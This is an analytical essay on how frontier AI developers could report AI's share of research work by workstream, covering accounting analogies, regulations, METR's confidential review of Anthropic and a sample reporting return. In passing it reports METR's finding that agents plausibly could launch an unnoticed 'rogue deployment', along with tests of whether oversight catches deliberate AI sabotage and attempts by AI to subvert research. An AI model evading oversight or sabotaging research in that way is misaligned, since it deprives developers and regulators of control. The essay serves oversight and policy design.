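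There is also a theoretical reason to expect companies to report combined figures. Economists have long argued that companies will voluntarily disclose everything, because the company with the best news reveals it, investors then suspect those that stay silent, and the company with the next best news has a reason to reveal it too. *Discretionary Disclosure of Proprietary Information in a Multisegment Firm* presents a model in which this argument holds for a company as a whole but not necessarily for each segment. If the company would rather withhold information and its segments are similar enough, it reports them together, because good news about one segment gives away bad news about another. Readers can make the same kind of inference from AI shares. If they know that AI does 64% of a company's 1,000 tasks and 40% of its 400 training tasks, they can calculate that it does 80% of the other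 600. The model may help explain why developers publish a single average.

Companies also appear to shift results between the segments they do report. *Consistent Good News and Inconsistent Bad News* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Shue, 2016) starts with the example of a manager who wants to look competent. If two projects have true results of 1.5 and 3.5, the manager can shift half a point between them and report 2 and 3, or 1 and 4, without changing the average of 2.5. If that average is better than people expected, the manager gains by reporting 2 and 3, because consistent good results look like skill. If it is worse, reporting 1 and 4 helps, because the wider spread makes the bad average look more like bad luck.

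Managers of real companies can do this by changing how they divide overhead costs. As the model predicts, segment earnings were more consistent when a company was doing well than when it was doing badly. Harbaugh and colleagues checked whether good times simply make businesses more alike. They found no such pattern in segment sales, which companies report before subtracting any costs, or in the earnings of artificial companies assembled from matched single-business firms. The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed a manager moving the costs, but these two checks make it less likely that the pattern arose without cost shifting.

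Haifeng You's *Valuation-driven profit transfer among corporate segments* (2014) examines a different motive for shifting profits between segments. If investors value one industry at 20 times its profits and another at 8 times, a company that moves $10 million of reported profit from the second to the first appears to be worth $120 million more. The paper found that segments in highly valued industries reported abnormally high profits, while segments in industries with low valuations reported abnormally low ones. The pattern was stronger when the valuations within a company were further apart. In the paper's model, companies have this incentive even if investors aren't fooled, so telling readers to be sceptical would not be enough to stop the shifting.

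Segment profits don't have to add up to the company's profit either, although the company must explain material differences. Wang and Ettredge (2015), in *Discretionary allocation of corporate income to segments*, found that some of these gaps reflected an honest attempt to show how segments were doing, while others reflected incentives to obscure it. According to *Segment reporting*, KPMG's handbook on the American rules, the SEC's staff have complained for years that companies disclose too few segments. After investors asked for better information, the FASB issued an update in 2023 that requires companies to disclose significant segment expenses and to report on segments during the year as well as at the end.

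These studies concern profits and share prices, and a frontier developer's motives may be different. It might want to report a high AI share to impress investors or a low one to avoid alarming a government, but its methods would be similar. For example, a developer that wanted its training work to look less automated could divide its shared tools by support requests instead of chip-hours, and no other figure would change enough to attract attention.

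### Remedies and their costs

**Restated series.** After a reorganisation, the company can recalculate earlier quarters as if the new teams had always existed. In the first example, training would then be at 33% both before and after the move, and infrastructure at 77%. The company would have to keep task-level records for years, including details of what individual employees did, because it can't tell from a stored total of "160 of 400" which 100 tasks moved. A company could also use restating to replace an awkward trend with a more convenient one, so it should leave the original series available.

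**Two periods of overlap.** If a company can't recalculate its past figures, it can publish figures on both the old and new bases for two quarters after a change. Suppose training's figure in the first quarter is 40% on the old basis and 33.3% on the new one, a gap of 6.7 points. In the next quarter, AI does 8 more of the tasks that moved and 8 more of those that stayed, so the figures are 44% and 36%, a gap of 8 points. With only one quarter of overlap, a reader might have subtracted 6.7 points from every older figure, but the second quarter shows that the gap varies and that this correction would be only approximate.

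An overlap would also help when the measuring tool changes. Anthropic's task index uses a Claude model to rate how automated each task is, and a newer model might rate the same task differently. The company could have both models rate the same quarter's tasks and publish the difference. The extra work in an overlap is mostly labelling things twice, although after a large reorganisation someone also has to guess which old team would have done a new piece of work.

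**Constant-weight indices.** Chan and colleagues note that researchers' time can shift between activities because a company's priorities change, even if automation does not. Statisticians handle a similar problem in price indices by holding the weights fixed. Suppose that a year after the first example, with no reorganisation, AI does 50% of 300 training tasks and 85% of 1,200 infrastructure tasks. The ordinary average rises from 64% to 78%. With the original weights of 40% and 60%, it rises only to 71%, so half of the 14-point increase came from the change in mix.

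Fixed weights don't correct for a reorganisation and can make its effect worse. If the company applies the old weights to the figures after the move in the first example, the index falls from 64% to 59.6%, even though the true total hasn't changed. The company has to restate the categories before it applies the weights. Fixed weights also go out of date, and a new task such as checking AI output has no weight in the base year. Updating the weights every year and linking each year's index to the last would solve most of the problem of outdated weights, but it makes the figure harder to explain.

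Companies should cap the share of work they classify as "other". The international accounting standard lets unreported segments make up as much as 25% of revenue, which would be far too much for AI figures. Even a 10% cap would allow "other" to be as large as a whole evaluation workstream. Suppose AI does 70 of a company's 100 evaluation tasks, and "other" contains another 100 tasks of unknown type. If all of those were really evaluation work, AI's true share of evaluation could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. If "other" contained only 20 tasks, the range would narrow to between 58% and 75%. The company should therefore base the cap on the size of its smallest important workstream, and publish AI's share of "other" along with a description of what it contains. However, a strict cap may lead staff or classifiers to force odd tasks into categories where they don't belong, and nobody outside the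 company would see this.

Companies that follow the international standard must allocate shared amounts on "a reasonable basis" and explain their policies where readers need them to understand the figures. A developer could likewise publish a rule for allocating shared staff and platforms, average its chip-hours over a year so that one large run doesn't distort the figures, and recalculate earlier periods whenever it changes the rule. Publishing the rule may reveal some of the developer's strategy, such as the proportion of its chips used for training, and any rule will fit some teams badly.

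Segment sales were a useful check for Harbaugh and colleagues because companies report them before dividing any shared costs. As an additional safeguard, a developer could likewise publish each workstream's AI share before adding any shared work. In the example of the shared tools team, this initial share would be 40% for training under either rule, and readers could see how much the allocation had added.

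These remedies mainly make one company's figures comparable over time. To compare companies, readers need categories that don't depend on anyone's organisation chart. Companies could provide these by reporting figures for a common task list, such as Epoch AI's, alongside figures for their own teams. Monitoring a training run, for example, would keep its label whichever team did it, so a reorganisation would leave the task figures unchanged. In the example of the two companies that do identical work, both would report 30% for core post-training and 85% for building environments. Epoch AI hopes its list will give developers a common vocabulary for describing in their model documentation where AI helps.

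The list would have to change, though. Epoch AI expects to add missing tasks, sharpen descriptions, reduce overlaps and rate the tasks again as AI improves. Each new version would interrupt the series much as a reorganisation does, so the publisher would need to number the versions, and companies to report under both the old and new versions for a time. A company would also have to label its work twice, once by team and once by task.

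Two companies could still apply the same list of categories differently. To find out how much this matters, they could both label the same few hundred sample records, with anything confidential removed. Suppose they put 30 out of 200 records in different categories. A gap of five percentage points between their figures for a category could easily come from labelling alone, while a gap of 40 points probably would not. The exercise would cost little if a model did the labelling, but the companies would have to agree on the sample. Records clean enough to share with a competitor may also be easier to classify than the rest.

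## Reporting requirements by workstream

No law or pledge in force appears to require a developer to report AI's share of the work in pretraining, infrastructure or any other workstream. Three are related, because they deal with how companies use or control their own models.

### What developers already have to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. The developer can send the summary confidentially. It also chooses what evidence to include, so a one-page summary with no figures could be enough.

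The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories need only describe to the European Commission's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. The reported terms don't cover AI's share of research, but the auditors could check such figures if anyone required them.

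OpenAI wants a law that makes developers track their progress publicly. It argued in September that transparency about risks, incidents and safeguards is not enough, because people can't have a meaningful say in AI's development unless they also understand how it is driving research inside the companies. OpenAI already publishes much of this data, so a requirement would probably be easier for it to meet than for a company that publishes none. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki also wants the safety frameworks that companies now adopt voluntarily to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. Neither proposal, as reported, specifies a breakdown by workstream.

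### Four possible designs

A reporting rule could take several forms, depending mainly on who reads the detailed figures.

| Design | Who sees each workstream's figures | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public breakdown | Everyone | Anyone can challenge it | Competitors read it too |
| Confidential breakdown | A regulator or auditor | It can include sensitive detail | The public has to trust the reader |
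| Industry-wide totals | The agency that adds them up | No company is named | Totals leak when companies are few |
| Outcome measures only | Nobody | They track what people fear most | They come late and don't show the cause |

OpenAI's November report already provides part of a public breakdown, with sections on where researchers spend their time and on agent use relative to labour costs. If a company had to publish figures for every workstream, its former staff and its competitors' engineers could judge whether they seemed plausible. But the company would also have the strongest reason to choose flattering definitions.

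Confidential review has precedents too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic shared for its February 2026 risk report: an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for signs of faster research, and the questions in the staff survey. In September Anthropic said it planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

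The nearest model for industry-wide reporting is the plan in METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) to assess companies one by one and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. The first assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it drew on nonpublic information about how the companies use their models internally, and concluded that their agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. METR could pool a conclusion like that across four companies without revealing much about any of them, which is harder to do with percentages.

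An outcome measure tracks how fast models improve, regardless of who or what did the work. Examples are pretraining loss and METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic.

### Feasibility and sensitivity

Chan and colleagues rate their metrics for feasibility and for sensitivity, which is roughly how reluctant a company would be to share the result. These are their ratings for four metrics that involve experiments on AI systems:

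| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on tests of research tasks | High | Low |
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |

Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee full disclosure. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong test scores to publish them for marketing and recruiting, while others may leave out weak results. For the sabotage tests, they consider overall results less sensitive than breakdowns, which could reveal which attacks work. A breakdown by workstream is sensitive for a similar reason if it shows where a company's review is least thorough.

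None of these experiments measures AI's share of a team's work. The closest metrics come from company records, and Chan and colleagues consider three of them relatively straightforward: researcher headcount, the distribution of computing power, and compute's share of research spending. Tracking how researchers spend their time would take somewhat more effort, and checking AI's output for defects, grouped by how closely people reviewed it, would take the most.

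They advise governments to develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. They consider four metrics promising for this: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, the distribution of compute, and compute's share of spending. Only the distribution of compute divides the work by type, though a company could easily record the workstream of each high-stakes decision.

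A single ratio, such as compute's share of spending, can mislead without the detail behind it. A company that spends $3 billion on research computing and $1 billion on research staff has a compute share of 75%. If it doubles its computing budget for a larger pretraining run and changes nothing else, the share rises to 86%. A regulator who saw only the ratio might think AI had replaced people.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

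METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best available test of confidential review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

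Anthropic evidently had figures by training stage and was willing to show them to an outsider. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself.) The public report gives no figures for acceleration at any single stage, or for AI's part in it.

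Not everyone on the team agreed that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled since the baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025, and the team said that a figure closer to 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised it. The team guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The redactions covered most of the key evidence, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

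Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could speed up other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that METR's findings would be harder for outsiders to verify, but also defended the redactions on commercial grounds. The worry about speeding up competitors deserves some weight even from people who don't care about Anthropic's profits, because publishing a method that let every competitor double its pace would worsen the problem the disclosure was meant to reveal.

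But readers lose a lot when evidence is withheld. On the 80% figure, Brinsa reports that people at Anthropic disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR based its estimate partly on evidence the public can't see, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but because the details are redacted, outsiders can't tell which workstream came closest to being one.

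The problem had come up before, when capabilities jumped with Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, quotes Anthropic as crediting the identifiable gains to human research, based on interviews with the people involved. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". The public can't properly check either Anthropic's claim that people caused this speedup or METR's claim that AI was probably behind most of another.

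Confidential access let METR check the wording of a public claim against private figures, which public readers could not do. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it judged more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

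However, the arrangement depended on the goodwill of Anthropic, which could decline individual requests and redact any non-public information. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how its compute was split between capabilities and safety, the kind of figure a workstream return would contain. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An agency with a legal right to the figures would not have to worry about losing access. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might produce the full report once, but a reporting duty would produce comparable figures every quarter.

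### Is the overall pace enough?

Some people would skip the breakdown by workstream and measure only the overall pace of AI progress. They fear that AI will improve faster than people can control it, and for that concern it hardly matters whether the extra speed comes from pretraining or from better-run clusters. METR could estimate the pace from benchmark scores without deciding what counts as research or which team owns a shared tool. Companies would also have fewer categories to argue about.

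According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" with two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the work, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. In its S-1, the document a company files before offering shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. In its review of the August risk report, METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

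In the December post, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also focuses on outcomes but warns against relying on a single measure. Pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, Kaplan also says that a company under a limit on loss could change its measured loss by altering how it trains a model or formats the test. Companies also measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of their loss curves. Kaplan favours using several measures together, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

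The examples in that summary support separating the stages. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a regulator who tracked only loss would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

Measuring the overall pace of progress doesn't reveal its cause either, and Anthropic's own threshold depends on the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread begun that year, offered another explanation after METR's report appeared. It attributed the industry's 2024 jump in pace to OpenAI, which was introducing reasoning models around that time. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Anthropic may therefore have been getting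 the same gains from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later, with little contribution from coding agents.

METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The capability index alone can't show how much those factors matter now, but monthly records for post-training would help. They would support nostalgebraist's explanation if AI led hardly any of that team's work while scores were rising fastest, and METR's if AI's share rose first and the team ran many more experiments. Neither pattern would be proof, but either would be better evidence than another score on the index.

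Changes also take time to show up in outcomes. Suppose a company's index normally rises by ten points a year, and then the pace doubles. After three months its models are only 2.5 points ahead of the old trend, which is easy to miss if each score is uncertain by three points either way. After nine months the gap is 7.5 points and fairly clear, but by then the company has had most of a year of faster progress. In practice, METR dated the faster growth from October 2025 and published its assessment in November 2026. Relying on public models makes the delay longer. Mowshowitz notes that recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR had already recommended in its May review that Anthropic report more leading indicators.

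A fast overall pace of research doesn't show where to intervene. If agents are writing most of the reinforcement-learning environments, the company may need more people to check the rewards. If the speed comes from agents that repair clusters, those extra reviewers would have little to do, and restricting what the repair agents can change would be more useful.

A breakdown would not settle every dispute. Toner and colleagues conclude that better access to indicators would be valuable, but new data may not reconcile experts who start from different assumptions about how AI research works. METR likewise found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The breakdown is therefore more useful alongside an outcome measure than in place of one.

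### Why industry totals leak

Industry-wide totals would show the public a trend without requiring any company to publish its own figures. But very few companies train frontier models, so the totals could still reveal individual companies' figures.

Suppose an agency publishes combined pretraining figures for companies A and B, showing that AI did 130,000 of 200,000 hours of work, or 65%. The public learns only this average, but company A, B's main competitor, can work out B's figure. A knows that it contributed 120,000 hours, 90,000 of them done by AI. It subtracts its own numbers from the totals and learns that AI did 40,000 of B's 80,000 hours, or exactly 50%.

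Rounding helps, but it removes information. If the agency says only that AI's average share was between 60% and 70%, company A can tell only that B's share was between 37.5% and 62.5%. But the public can't see any change in the average that stays within the same ten-point range.

Statistical offices have dealt with this for decades, and they commonly use three rules:

- A minimum-count rule hides a total if too few companies contributed to it. The minimum is often three, because with two contributors each can work out the other's figure.
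- A dominance rule hides a total if one or two companies account for most of it.
- The *p*-percent rule hides a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within *p* percent.

Suppose AI did 60,000, 30,000, 5,000 and 3,000 hours of pretraining work at four companies. The total of 98,000 passes the minimum-count rule. But the second-largest company can subtract its own 30,000 and conclude that the largest has at most 68,000, which is about 13% above the true figure. If *p* is 15, the office has to hide the total.

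If the office hides one figure, it may have to hide others. When a table gives totals for five workstreams and a grand total, a reader can recover one missing workstream by subtraction, so the office must remove at least one more, which statisticians call complementary suppression. In a table with only four to six contributors, this might leave little to publish. The rules also depend on companies not cooperating. With three contributors, any two could pool their figures and calculate the third's.

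An industry-wide aggregate that reveals no company's confidential data may still hide the company that matters most. If AI leads 90% of pretraining at one company and 30% at three others of the same size, the industry average is 45%. Aggregates are better suited to counts of incidents, where readers mainly want to know whether something is happening. California plans to use them this way, with a yearly report of anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents from 2027.

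### Burden, gaming and false precision

METR spent about 27 person-weeks on its assessment, and Anthropic staff spent additional time giving interviews and supplying data. No agency could repeat that for every company each quarter. A report based on samples would take much less time. If checkers spent ten minutes on each task and reviewed 200 tasks in each of six workstreams, they would need 200 hours a quarter, or five weeks of one person's time. Anthropic already sorts and rates thousands of tasks for its public index, so it has done much of the preparation. A company without good records would have to create them first, which is a reason to limit the duty to the largest developers, as California does.

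Companies could try to influence the figures in either direction. One that is selling shares may want its research to look highly automated, while one close to a safety threshold may want the opposite. Kaplan's objection to a cap on loss also applies here. If a rule capped the share of pretraining tasks that AI may lead, a company could have a researcher approve each small step so that the same work counted as collaboration. A regulator should therefore respond to the figures with questions, not automatic penalties. An auditor should also draw the sample of 200 tasks directly from the company's logs, since the company could pick convenient ones. Companies could still reclassify work between research and product, so the return needs a separate line for disputed work.

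A precise-looking number can also mislead when nobody has gamed it. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's acceleration covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, and other reasonable ways to analyse those scores gave a wider range. For a workstream, a share of 31% from 200 sampled tasks has a sampling margin of about six points either way, and rater error would add to that. A rise to 33% the next quarter could be sampling error alone. The return should give ranges, and any threshold should allow for them, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number.

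### A sample one-page return

The example return below uses an invented company and numbers, and combines a confidential breakdown with a less detailed public one. As in Anthropic's index, "AI-led" means that AI does most of a task under supervision. The ranges assume a sample of 200 tasks per row, with each task's chance of selection proportional to the time a human would need to do it.

| Workstream | Staff hours | Share of research compute | AI-led work (95% range) | AI-led work a person checked in detail | Public band |
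|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 40,000 | 45% | 18% (13–24%) | 90% | Under 25% |
| Post-training | 60,000 | 35% | 31% (25–38%) | 70% | 25–50% |
| Infrastructure | 80,000 | 3% | 56% (49–63%) | 40% | 50–75% |
| Evaluation | 30,000 | 7% | 44% (37–51%) | 55% | 25–50% |
| Safety research | 30,000 | 8% | 27% (21–34%) | 80% | 25–50% |
| Disputed product work | 60,000 | 2% | 79% (73–84%) | 30% | Over 75% |

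The columns are most informative together. In infrastructure, AI leads 56% of the work and nobody checks 60% of that in detail, so about a third of infrastructure work goes into use without a detailed check. In pretraining the figure is about 2%, and a company-wide average would hide this difference. A regulator would probably ask about infrastructure first, although pretraining has a more direct effect on the next model.

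Different readers would see different parts of the return:

| Part | How often | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| All numerical columns, with notes on any change of method | Quarterly | Regulator and auditor |
| Capability scores, including internal models | Quarterly | Regulator and auditor; the public six months later |
| Public bands | Quarterly | Everyone |
| The sampled tasks and the logs behind them | Yearly | Auditor only |
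| Notice that AI-led work in a row has risen by 15 points or more in a quarter | Within 15 days | Regulator |

In California, a developer could attach the return to the quarterly summary it already sends, and the auditors hired under the White House accord could check the sample. Staff hours and compute stay confidential because together they would show competitors how a company divides its effort.

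The bands reveal much less. A competitor would learn that AI leads between a quarter and half of the company's post-training work, but nothing about the methods. To keep small errors from looking like real changes, a workstream would change band only after its figure had been across the boundary for two quarters in a row. That would delay public notice of a change by three months, but the regulator would already have the underlying numbers.
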